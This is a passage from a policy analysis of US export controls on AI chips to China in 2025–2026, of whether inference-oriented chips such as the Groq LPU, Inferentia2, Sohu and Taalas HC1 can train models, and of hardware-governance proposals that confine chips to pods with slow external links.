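Nvidia again began designing chips to stay just within the export limits. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a new chip for China, the RTX 6000D, would have a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, against a limit of 1,400 GB/s. That is about a third of the H20's bandwidth, so a single user's answers would appear about a third as fast.

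By then the government had decided to allow H20 sales again. Nvidia announced on July 14 that officials had promised to grant the licenses they had begun requiring three months earlier. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Few sales followed, because Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s. Trump announced in December that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to China in return for a 25 percent share.

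### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau if a chip is below both of these limits:

- Processing: a TPP of 21,000.
- Memory: a total bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s between the chip and its memory chips, whether or not they share a package.

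The bureau names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so the bureau seems to have based the limits on its specifications, much as it based the 2022 limits on those of the A100. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceeds both limits.

The rule does not limit a chip's interconnect bandwidth, but an applicant must report it, and an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the figure. To stop manufacturers from hiding memory traffic, the rule requires them to count every connection to memory as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth.

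These limits do nothing to steer buyers toward serving models. Running at the H800's speed, 2,048 H200s could repeat DeepSeek's 54-day training run, and their faster links and larger memory might shorten it. If the memory limit ever excludes a chip that the other limits allow, that chip will have modest arithmetic speed and very fast memory, which would make it excellent for writing answers but poor for training.

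Each license's conditions are also written on the assumption that buyers will train models. A Chinese cloud company that rents out the chips may not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless the bureau agrees. The bureau expects the facility that receives the chips to control its customers' access for "AI model training and inference".

The rule does restrict quantity. Exports of a product to China and Macau, measured in total TPP, may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Read literally, this excludes chips made only for China, like the H20, because a chip with no US shipments has an export limit of zero. The product must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Together these conditions end the practice of designing a special chip just under each new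 threshold, at least for this kind of license.

The cap on the H200 is generous. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cite an estimate that Chinese buyers could purchase just under a million H200s. That is more than twice as many comparable chips as the researchers expected Chinese factories to make in the year. Those H200s would have the same total arithmetic throughput as more than six million H20s.

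### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains that exporters had needed a license since 2023 to ship advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if its data center was in Singapore or Malaysia. But the same company could still rent chips that someone else owned. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which the bureau concluded that its export rules did not cover selling computing power over a network.

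The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that freedom on November 19. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world now needs a license if they know the data center will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies that are based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a license then.

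Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000. That equals about 758 H100s or H200s, or about 5,070 H20s. At DeepSeek's speed per chip, 758 H800s would need almost five months to pre-train DeepSeek-V3 and about four years to pre-train a model like Llama 3.1 405B.

The rule's license requirement does not distinguish training from inference. It depends on the volume of computing and where the customer is headquartered, so a customer who only serves finished models is treated the same as one who trains them. In the summary, the bureau says the rule aims to make it harder for companies from these countries to train advanced models, but in the background section it refers to computing power for "training or running of advanced SI models" (an executive order has replaced "AI" with "SI", for Super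 Intelligence, in federal documents). The bureau makes one exception based on use, for commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops and social media, because it says they do not pose the same threat.

The chips needed to serve a popular model can easily exceed the threshold. DeepSeek reported that on one day in February 2025 it used an average of about 1,800 H800s to answer all its users, with a peak of 2,224. The average is equivalent to 28.7 million TPP, or 2.4 times the threshold, and the peak number of chips was higher than the 2,048 used to train the model.

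A limit on each data center would still favor serving, because an operator could divide those 1,800 chips among three sites and lose little, whereas a training run would suffer from the separation. However, the bureau adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a whole. Large online services commonly send each request to whichever site has room, so this definition could cover an ordinary serving fleet as well as a training run spread over several cities. To stay below the threshold, the operator would have to run the sites separately, which is inconvenient for serving and much worse for training.

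Customers could try to evade the limit by renting from many unconnected companies. Before the rule appeared, Tang and Tran described this problem for any threshold on rented computing. Members of their working group thought that if a sensitive job could be split across ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower. For this rule, a threshold ten times lower would be about 76 H100s, which is fewer than ten servers. Cloud companies would then have to investigate many universities and small firms with no connection to large-scale training.

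### The dispute over exporting inference capacity

The officials who approved the H20 sales argued that the chip was too weak to matter and that selling it served American interests. Trump called the H20 obsolete. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called it Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said the United States wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, whose chips and software could then compete with Nvidia's elsewhere.

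Twenty former officials and policy specialists, including former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, replied in a letter to Lutnick that month. They argued that the H20 was a powerful inference chip and that inference had produced much of the recent progress in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The letter's argument about the chip is the stronger one. Officials ranked the H20 by its arithmetic speed, which was far behind, but its memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed largely determines how fast a reasoning model works.

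The amount of inference has also grown. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem needs about 50 times as much decoding as one that answers in 200. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, may write far more. Developers also need inference to make new models, because in reinforcement learning the model generates many attempts at each task and learns from the results. A country with plenty of H20s could therefore run more agents and do more reinforcement learning, even if pre-training remained slow.

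Whether that is a reason to block the chips depends on the purpose of the control. If the aim is only to stop the training of larger models, serving is a permitted use, and cheap decoding in China is a success. The letter's signatories wanted to preserve an American lead in AI as a whole, which depends on how many models a country can run as well as how good they are. Reinforcement learning complicates both aims because it uses serving capacity to improve models.

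The evidence so far weighs against the claim that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. Tang and Tran report that Beijing has approved imports selectively, sometimes requiring companies to also buy a minimum share of Chinese chips. They conclude that the H200 policy helps Chinese companies train leading models in the short term without slowing China's move to its own chips. That doesn't prove that a ban would work better, and they also warn that stricter conditions on American chips and cloud services can push China toward domestic supply.

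### What was on sale in late 2026

None of the main changes the bureau lists in the November rule concerns the January policy. American companies can therefore still apply to sell China the H200, the MI325X and slower chips, while Blackwell and newer chips face a presumption of denial. According to Tang and Tran, each approved H200 must pass through a laboratory in the United States on its way from Taiwan, which allows the government to collect a 25 percent tariff.

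A license does not guarantee a sale. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers. It had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow them in. Chips have also reached China without licenses. SemiAnalysis found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have arrived there, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

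Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the new threshold have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license or cut off access. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule appeared. It also suggests that Chinese developers may now train their models in China and serve them from abroad. The chips inside China would then do the training, the opposite of what a policy of exporting only inference hardware would aim for.

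## Chips built for inference and whether they can train

Nvidia's H20 was an ordinary GPU with most of its arithmetic speed removed, so it could still train models, only more slowly. Several companies now design chips specifically for inference, and a treaty or export rule could in principle allow those chips and restrict the rest. This would work only if the chips were incapable of training, meaning that a large training run would be impractical even for an operator who worked hard to get around their limits. Being optimized for inference is a much weaker requirement, because it means only that a chip serves models more cheaply than a general-purpose chip does.

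It is difficult to design an incapable chip because training and serving use mostly the same arithmetic. During serving, a layer multiplies its input x by its weights W to get an output y:

y = xW

Training starts with the same multiplication and adds two more in the backward pass. If g is the correction to the output, the chip computes:

correction to the input = gWᵀ

correction to the weights = xᵀg

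The superscript ᵀ means that the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. All three are matrix multiplications with the same number of operations, so a circuit that is fast at one is usually fast at the others. To obstruct training, a designer has to find something else that training needs and serving doesn't.

### Features that would obstruct training

Limited memory could keep an inference chip from training models, because training takes about eight times as much memory as serving the same model at 16 bits. The Groq 3 LPU, which Nvidia sells for fast decoding, has only 500 MB of SRAM, a type of memory on the processor itself. Nvidia obtained the design by licensing technology from the startup Groq for $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap*. Nvidia lists the chip's memory bandwidth as 150 terabytes per second, several times that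 of a Rubin GPU. A rack of 256 chips holds 128 GB, which is enough to serve a model of 70 billion weights at 8 bits, but the full training state of the same model would fill nine racks.

The small memory is also a problem for serving. The 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 of these chips, although its weights would fit on one H100. Operators can get around the limit by adding memory. Nvidia already puts 12 terabytes of ordinary DDR5 memory in each rack, which could hold the training state of a model with 750 billion weights. DDR5 is far slower than SRAM, but it may be fast enough for the optimizer's running averages, which the chips need only once per training step. The rack also has plenty of computing power, about as much as 160 H100s at 8 bits.

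Leaving out the chip's fast links would obstruct training across many chips, but it would also prevent operators from serving any model too big for one chip. The limit would also be easy to get around, because every chip needs some connection to receive prompts and return answers. On the Atlas 350, a Huawei card for inference, the ordinary connection to the host computer carries 64 GB/s each way, according to Lockwood. DeepSeek trained V3 over InfiniBand links of 50 GB/s each way. An operator could therefore put a standard network card in the server and send gradients through the host. The Groq racks already have one such card in every tray of eight chips, ServeTheHome reports. A limit on links therefore has to cover the whole server, and a regulator could apply such a limit to ordinary chips too.

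A chip could also do without high-precision arithmetic. Operators often serve models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits and lose little quality, while training adds up many tiny corrections that rounding can erase. But developers have learned to train at lower and lower precision. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication at 8 bits, and in 2025 Nvidia's researchers reported pre-training a model of 12 billion weights mostly at 4 bits. Software can also assemble precise multiplications from imprecise ones. Any 8-bit whole number can be written as 16a + b, where a and b have 4 bits each, so the product of two such numbers is:

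(16a + b)(16c + d) = 256ac + 16(ad + bc) + bd

This replaces one 8-bit multiplication with four 4-bit ones (ac, ad, bc and bd). A 16-bit multiplication would take sixteen. A chip with only 4-bit multipliers would be roughly four to sixteen times slower at conventional training, provided it adds up the products at higher precision. That is a serious handicap, but much less than the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want from limits on links.

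Scher and Thiergart see more promise in chips that perform their operations in a fixed order. They write that some inference chips may already be hard to train on because they lack the operations for the backward pass. Whether a fixed-order chip can train depends partly on whether the order is fixed in software or in the circuit. The Groq chip's order is fixed in software. According to Jon Peddie Research, its compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, sets in advance the clock cycle for each calculation and transfer. A training run repeats nearly the same step thousands of times, so it could also follow such a schedule if someone wrote the compiler for it.

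Etched, an American startup, went further with a chip called Sohu. In its 2024 announcement, Etched said it had built the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, directly into the chip's hardware. Sohu therefore could not run most older kinds of AI model, including the recommendation models that choose ads on Instagram. Whether it could train a transformer would depend on details of the circuit. If programmers can choose which matrices the chip multiplies, they can compute most of the backward pass by loading g and Wᵀ in place of x and W. The remaining operations are a small part of the arithmetic, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a highly competent adversary could move them to other chips or approximate them.

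This substitution fails if the circuit always carries out the transformer's next operation before it releases a result. The chip could then do only the forward pass, which is a third of the arithmetic in training, and ordinary chips would have to do the rest. An operator could also estimate the gradient from forward passes alone, by changing the weights slightly at random and measuring whether the predictions improve. But each measurement gives very little information about billions of weights, so pre-training a large model this way would be extremely slow.

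A fixed order may make the chip useless when developers change their models. Etched's design seems to be more flexible than its first announcement suggested. By mid-2026 its systems were also running Mamba, which is not a transformer, according to Converge Digest.

### What companies sell for inference

| Chip | Intended use | What might obstruct training | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
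| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | Fast decode | 500 MB of memory | In full production since August |
| Amazon Inferentia2 | Inference | Few links to other chips | Still available, no successor listed |
| Etched Sohu | Transformer inference | Partly fixed operations | First racks shipped in summer |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX | Prefill | Slower memory | Off the roadmap since March |
| Google TPU 8i | Inference and reinforcement learning | Smaller scale-up network than the TPU 8t | Announced, "coming soon" |
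| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Prefill | Slower memory | On sale since March |
| Taalas HC1 | Serving Llama 3.1 8B | Weights built into the circuit | Trial service since February |

The best public evidence that an inference chip can train comes from Amazon's Inferentia2. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *Amazon’s AI Self Sufficiency*, describe it as nearly the same chip as Trainium1, which Amazon sold for training, except that it has two ports for links to other chips instead of four.

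Rand (2023), in *Deep Learning Training on AWS Inferentia*, trained a small image-recognition model on both Trainium1 and Inferentia2. Trainium1 was faster, but on the smallest servers Inferentia2 did about 39 percent more training per dollar. Rand's follow-up a year later, *AI Model Optimization on AWS Inferentia and Trainium*, describes training a similar model on a small Inferentia2 server. The untuned program processed 252 images per second. Rand raised this to 1,093 with a few changes to the settings, mainly by switching to 16-bit numbers and loading ten batches at a time. Amazon's own software supports training on Inferentia2, so Rand didn't have to modify the chip.

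These experiments reveal little about large language models, though. Rand's model was small enough for one chip, and the images were random noise, so the tests measured speed, not whether the model learned anything. Patel and colleagues write that weak networking and software bugs made both Inferentia2 and Trainium1 disappointing for training generative models. Amazon used the chips for inference and to train simpler models, such as ones that detect credit card fraud. On Prime Day in 2024, it ran a shopping assistant on more than 80,000 of them. Trainium1, although sold for training, was therefore also better at serving large models than at training them.

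Amazon no longer seems to develop Trainium and Inferentia as separate lines. AWS, its cloud division, documents three generations of Trainium but only two of Inferentia. Patel and colleagues expected most Trainium2 chips to be used for inference.

Google, by contrast, has split its TPUs into a training chip, the 8t, and an inference chip, the 8i. The 8i has 288 GB of fast memory. The 8t has about 210 GB, if the two petabytes that Vahdat gives for a group of 9,600 chips are divided equally, so the inference chip has more room for a training state. Both chips support the same programming tools, including MaxText, Google's example code for pre-training language models. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* recommends the 8i for inference and for post-training, including reinforcement learning. It describes another TPU, the 8tx, as optimized for confidential inference and "also great for small-scale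 training".

Nvidia and Huawei have both designed chips for prefill. Arithmetic speed limits this phase, so expensive high-bandwidth memory is wasted on it, as SemiAnalysis explains. Nvidia's Rubin CPX was to have cheaper graphics memory and, by Lockwood's figures, 20 percent faster 4-bit arithmetic than the ordinary Rubin GPU. A chip like this would be a poor choice of hardware to permit under a rule against training, because training also depends heavily on arithmetic.

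Nvidia replaced the CPX on its roadmap with the Groq chips in March 2026. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, said the idea was only postponed, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*. An unconfirmed report, *Nvidia Reportedly Restarts and Redesigns Rubin CPX GPU for AI Prefill*, describes a new version planned for early 2027 that would have high-bandwidth memory after all, making it even more like an ordinary GPU.

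Epoch AI notes that Huawei makes two versions of its Ascend 950 from the same processor. The 950PR, for prefill, has 128 GB of memory at 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT has 144 GB at 4 terabytes per second, and Huawei planned to release it in the last quarter of 2026. TrendForce reports that the 950DT is for both decode and training, because both need high memory bandwidth and fast links. But according to Tom's Hardware, the two versions have the same arithmetic speed and link speed, with links running at 2 terabytes per second. Even the slightly reduced 950PR in the Atlas 350 card performs 425 trillion 16-bit operations per second, almost three times as many as an H20.

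A law could not simply refer to "inference chips", because companies choose that label based on the customers they have in mind. Huawei sells one chip for both decode and training, and Google recommends its inference chip for reinforcement learning. A regulator would have to measure what a chip can do.

### Why nobody sells a chip that cannot train

Customers pay for faster or cheaper answers, and they gain nothing from a chip's inability to train. Nvidia cites a test by the firm Artificial Analysis in which a Groq rack generated 3,400 tokens per second, running a model with 31 billion weights on texts of 100,000 tokens. That was four times as fast as the nearest competitor, though StorageReview cautions that Nvidia's system was private, while the competitors' were public services with real customers. A large gain in speed is still a reason to accept a chip with 500 MB of memory, and any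 difficulty in training on it is a side effect.

Making a chip incapable of training would save the manufacturer little, because the backward pass uses the same multipliers as the forward pass. The customer could not use the chip to fine-tune models when demand is low, and might find it harder to resell. Models may also change, and Patel and colleagues warn that a company that specializes its chips too early may end up with the wrong balance of circuits for later models.

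A regulator could create the missing demand. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors would not need to monitor chips that cannot contribute to a large training run. An operator who bought such chips could avoid having foreign inspectors and cameras in the building, which might be worth a higher price or slower service. But the inspectors would first have to be convinced that the chips were limited enough, and Scher and Thiergart think that some current inference chips are not. They cite Rand's 2023 post as evidence that some could be used for training without much effort.

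Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of making suitable chips as medium and estimate that it would take one to four years. Elsewhere in the same report they are more pessimistic. They expect development and testing to take at least two years, and probably longer, before mass production can begin, and they say the task may turn out to be "extremely difficult or effectively impossible". One reason is that the chip would have to withstand training methods that nobody has invented yet, including methods designed specifically for it. They published these estimates in November 2024. Two years later, none of the chips in the table appears to have been designed to be bad at training, judging by their makers' descriptions.

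The estimate assumes that the adversary is a government with a large budget. Scher and Thiergart point out that companies are usually less capable than governments, more inclined to obey the law and more likely to have whistleblowers, so a chip that merely lacks the backward pass could still be useful in domestic regulation. In either case, existing chips would remain unchanged, so the new chips would have to make up a substantial share of the world's computing power before an agreement could rely on them.

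### Chips with one model built in

Taalas, a Toronto startup, has come closest to making a chip that cannot train. It builds a model's weights into the transistors, so the chip does not have to fetch them from memory (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026). Its first chip, the HC1, can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model (heise online, *AI inference cast in silicon*). Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 generates 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, almost ten times as fast as the best alternative.

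No software can retrain these weights, because they are part of the circuit. Even if an operator computed a gradient on other hardware, the chip could not apply it. This limit would remain if the operator left the agreement, because it does not depend on cameras, seals or the operator's good faith.

Building a model into a chip also makes ordinary updates difficult. Willison (2026) pointed out in February that the HC1 was already out of date when Taalas introduced it, because Meta had released the built-in model in July 2024. Taalas needs about two months to turn a new model into a chip, and the customer then has to replace the hardware, while a GPU operator only has to load a new file. Larger models need more chips, which multiplies the expense. The HC1 is almost as big as an H100 and holds 8 billion weights, and Wccftech reports that Taalas uses 30 chips for DeepSeek's R1 model. If someone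 discovered a dangerous flaw in a model, the operator could not correct its built-in weights.

The HC1 does allow limited changes through low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves the large matrix of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

y = xW + xAB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,000 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many. A developer can train the adapter on a GPU and load it onto the chip to give the model a new style or specialty, or to reduce a flaw. A verifier who knows which model is in the circuit therefore does not know exactly how the chip will behave.

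Taalas plans to put a leading model on its second generation of chips, which Bajic expected to be in use this winter. In August AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, agreed to buy Taalas and said it would combine the technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). Nvidia sells its Groq racks to work alongside racks of Rubin GPUs. A data center with both kinds of chip could still train models on its GPUs, even if half of its chips could only run inference.

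A chip with fixed weights can also help train a different model by generating text for it to learn from. At 17,000 tokens per second, one HC1 would produce about 1.5 billion tokens a day. A thousand of them would take ten days to produce as many tokens as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Text from the HC1's small model would be of limited value for training a leading model, but text from a chip with a leading model built in would not have that limitation.

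## Small groups of chips joined by slow links: the fixed set and the 1 Mb/s limit

A regulator can leave chips at full speed and instead restrict how many of them work closely together. Two proposals do this by putting chips in small groups, called pods. The links out of each pod can carry users' questions and answers but are too slow for the gradients needed to train one model across several pods. In the earlier proposal, the manufacturer builds the restriction into the chips, while the later one uses ordinary chips and slow network equipment.

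### The fixed set

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for ideas of this kind in October 2023, in the same rule that ended its link test for individual chips. BIS (2023) wanted technical ways to stop buyers from combining enough fast chips to train large models with worrying capabilities. It could then exempt chips with such a safeguard from the export controls. The bureau's example was a product with up to 256 AI chips whose communication with the outside was limited to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Buyers could still train small and medium-sized models on it.

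Limiting data in one direction could be enough, because pods that train together must both send their gradients and receive the average. If the limit applied only to outgoing data, the operator could still load new models quickly.

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, addressed the bureau's question less than three months later in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. The paper discusses two ways to limit how buyers use American chips, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. One is the "fixed set", a group of chips that connect at high speed only with each other.

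*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a manufacturer could enforce this. The manufacturer would assemble the pod and authorize each chip to connect only with the others in it. A protected circuit in the chip, called a hardware root of trust, would secure this arrangement. In the bureau's example, the circuit holds a secret key that the chip uses to sign messages so the other chips can identify it. The chips would also check for altered firmware or extra chips in the pod, and stop working if they found either.

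O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised only a few devices could use them as a bridge to carry averaged gradients from one pod to another. An attacker could also send data through the host computer, although this would be slower. One defense is to encrypt everything that leaves a chip and control who receives the keys. The H100 already has circuits to encrypt its connection to the host, but future chips would probably need similar circuits for NVLink. Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, and nobody has settled how an operator could replace a broken member of a fixed set without making it possible to add unauthorized chips.

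O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and communicates with only a limited number of other chips, and a regulator can later raise or lower that number. The size of the pod therefore isn't fixed in the factory, but attackers could try to forge the regulator's instructions.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, would use export quotas to create demand for such chips. A company in certain countries could import 200 H100-equivalents a year without a license, or 1,700 if the chips had certified safeguards, which might include fixed sets. The proposal excludes China and Russia, because a determined government might defeat the safeguards. It would therefore do nothing to change what China, the main target of the US rules, can buy.

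### Slow equipment for ordinary chips

Scher and Thiergart adapted the fixed set so that governments could apply it to chips already in use. The operator would connect each pod to the outside through a device with a physical switch. In one position the device would limit traffic to perhaps 1 Mb/s, and in the other it would run at a normal data-center speed such as 400 Gb/s. Inspectors could check the switch's position with security cameras and occasional visits. Scher and Thiergart rate this plan as highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years. Operators could start by unplugging the fast cables.

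The slow device would have to be the pod's only connection. A hidden 5G phone link can carry about 500 Mb/s, almost five times what a pod might need to take part in a training run using the methods that send the least data. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

The same equipment could also restrict serving. Four H100s have 320 GB of memory, much less than the weights of Llama 3.1 405B need at 16 bits. An operator whose pods had only four chips could show that it was not serving models of that size efficiently.

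### From gradients to 1 Mb/s

Scher and Thiergart compared the data rates that Llama 3.1 405B needs for serving and for training, to find a limit that would permit the first and obstruct the second. They chose pods of 128 H100s because Meta used that many for one copy of the model during most of pre-training. The full training run used 16,384 chips, the equivalent of 128 pods.

In ordinary training, every pod sends and receives a full set of gradients, about 812 GB, in each step of 6.2 seconds. It therefore needs:

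812 GB ÷ 6.2 s = 131 GB/s in each direction

This estimate assumes that a central server with fast connections averages the gradients, so each pod sends its gradients only once. Common methods without such a server move more data, so the estimate tends to understate how hard training would be.

For serving, Scher and Thiergart counted the tokens that users' prompts would bring into a pod. Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and 17 bits are enough to identify any of them. Meta reported that 16 H100s could process roughly 5,000 prompt tokens per second. Scaled up to 128 chips, this gives:

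5,000 × (128 ÷ 16) × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 KB/s

Answers take less bandwidth, about 17 KB/s, because decode is slower than prefill. As a check, each pod in Meta's training run processed about 45 KB/s of text.

Gradients therefore need about 1.5 million times the data rate of tokens. But an operator who wanted to break the rules would not use ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart assume that low-communication training could reduce each exchange to a hundredth of its size and let the pods work for 100 steps between exchanges. A pod would then need:

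8.12 GB ÷ 620 s = 13.1 MB/s in each direction

They propose a limit of 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s, in each direction to make even this kind of training about a hundred times slower. One exchange would take 18 hours, while the computing between exchanges takes about 10 minutes. If the pods waited for each exchange to finish, a three-month training run would take about 26 years.

The allowance for better training methods uses up most of the original gap. Training now needs 154 times as much data as serving, so slowing it by the desired factor of about 100 puts the proposed limit at only about 1.5 times the rate that prompts need.

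The 1 GB/s bandwidth in the bureau's 2023 example would have made ordinary training of this model about 131 times slower. But it is 76 times what the low-communication run needs, so it would not have slowed that run.

### Splitting one model between pods

An operator could try to avoid exchanging gradients by using pipeline parallelism, with different layers of one model in different pods. Scher and Thiergart consider 128 pods that train a model 128 times as deep as Llama. To make this as easy as possible, they assume that only 5,000 values represent each token between layers, compared with Llama's 16,384. At two bytes per value, each token takes 10,000 bytes, so the limit allows:

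125,000 bytes per second ÷ 10,000 bytes per token = 12.5 tokens per second

If the operator could compress this data a hundredfold, the rate would rise to 1,250 tokens per second. Meta trained Llama at about 2.6 million tokens per second, roughly 2,000 times as fast.

However, this comparison makes the limit look stronger than it is. If the deeper model also had 128 times as many weights, each token would need about 128 times as much computing, and the same chips could train it at only about 20,000 tokens per second even with fast links. Dropping from that speed to 1,250 tokens per second is a 16-fold slowdown, well short of 100-fold. Without compression the slowdown would be 1,600-fold, so the result depends on how much developers could compress activations. Scher and Thiergart mention that new model designs might allow much more compression than today's designs do.

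In this example, though, the model's size is a greater obstacle than the links. At 20,000 tokens per second, training on the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3 would take 23 years.

### How large a pod can be

Pod size limits how much slow links can slow training, because an operator can always train on a single pod. One pod of 128 H100s would take 128 times as long as Meta's 16,384 chips. With a 1 Mb/s limit, 128 pods training together would be about 105 times slower than with fast links, which is hardly faster than one pod alone. Lowering the limit further would therefore slow training only slightly more.

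With pods of 1,024 chips, slow links would slow the same run by at most a factor of 16, however slow they were. These pods would also need about 680 KB/s for prompts, more than five times the proposed limit.

Smaller pods make training harder. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 TB of memory, enough for Llama's weights but not for its training state, which takes about 6.5 TB at 16 bytes per weight. To train it, the operator would have to spread each copy of the model over several pods and send activations over the slow links between them. But Scher and Thiergart expect serving to become significantly more efficient as pods grow to perhaps 128 chips, so small pods would also make answers more expensive.

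The number of chips is also an unreliable measure of what a pod can do. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved, 128 H800s would need about 2.4 years to repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia's Rubin is about four times as fast at 16 bits, so 128 Rubins with the same utilization would need about seven months, without any link to other pods. A treaty that defined a pod as 128 chips would therefore become weaker with each new generation of chips. Defining a pod by computing power would avoid this, but operators would then have to serve ever larger models on fewer chips.

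### One limit for different models

Training a larger model does not require faster links if the number of chips and the batch size stay the same, because each step takes longer in proportion to the extra gradients exchanged. Serving a larger model can use slower links, because the pod processes fewer tokens per second. The limit is therefore hardest to set for small models. By the same estimate, a pod serving a model with 40 billion weights could take in about 850 KB/s of prompts, almost seven times the limit.

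Mixture-of-experts models also process tokens quickly. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so a pod might need around 930 KB/s for prompts. Training such a model also requires more communication, because the gradients cover all the weights but each token uses only a few of them. For the same chips and batch size, the gradients would need about 18 times the data rate of Llama's. If a regulator considered only DeepSeek-V3 and allowed about 18 Mb/s, the operator could use the same links to train a model without experts, like Llama, and the slowdown would fall from a factor of 105 to about 6.

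A single limit therefore has to be low enough to obstruct training for the model that needs the least communication to train, and high enough to allow serving for the model that needs the most communication to serve. Compressing the tokens would make serving easier. Scher and Thiergart use 17 bits per token to be cautious and believe less than one bit may be possible. Even at four bits, DeepSeek-V3's prompts would need about 220 KB/s, which is above the limit.

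### The allowance for better training methods

The proposed limit depends most on how much developers can reduce the data that pods exchange. The table uses Llama and 128 pods of 128 H100s.

| Reduction in data exchanged | Rate each pod needs to train at full speed | Limit for a hundredfold slowdown | Slowdown with a 1 Mb/s limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 GB/s | 1.3 GB/s | 128 |
| 100 times | 1.3 GB/s | 13 MB/s | 128 |
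| 10,000 times | 13 MB/s | 131 KB/s | 105 |
| 100,000 times | 1.3 MB/s | 13 KB/s | 10 |
| 1,000,000 times | 131 KB/s | 1.3 KB/s | 1 |

In the first two rows, the operator would do better to train on a single pod. Scher and Thiergart assume the reduction in the third row. If developers achieved a reduction ten times larger, slowing training a hundredfold would require a limit of 13 KB/s, far below the 85 KB/s needed for prompts. The regulator would then have to accept faster training or slower serving.

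Scher and Thiergart call their allowance "rough and a large source of error". They multiplied results from separate experiments. The experiments on less frequent exchanges used models of up to about a billion weights, and those on compression covered only fine-tuning. They also assumed that the pods would exchange data every 100 steps. But a pod could continue training on its own during the 18 hours that an exchange takes, completing about 10,000 steps. If averaging that rarely still produced a good model, the limit would hardly slow training.

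Developers have so far had little reason to find out how much communication can be reduced. In an ordinary data center, it may take up about 10 percent of the time, so eliminating it would save only that much time. With a 1 Mb/s limit, communication would take more than 99 percent of the time, and a government trying to evade the limit would gain far more from better methods. Past progress may therefore be a poor guide to what such a government could achieve. Scher and Thiergart still think these methods are unlikely to close the gap between gradients and tokens completely.

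The serving estimate is also uncertain. Scher and Thiergart scaled up a result from 16 chips to 128, which they call a major source of error because each chip in a larger pod may process more tokens. They describe the 1 Mb/s figure as an illustration and say that a real limit would require extensive work with AI developers. The calculation also assumes that training consists mainly of updating weights. If developers used most of their computing to generate training data, the limit would not slow that work.

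### What the limit would cost users

People using a text chatbot would notice little difference. A prompt of 10,000 tokens is about 21 KB, which takes 0.17 seconds to enter the pod. The links could become congested when a pod processes many long prompts at once, especially with the smaller or sparser models described above. Operators would also have to convert text to tokens outside the pod, because ordinary text takes about twice as much space as 17-bit tokens.

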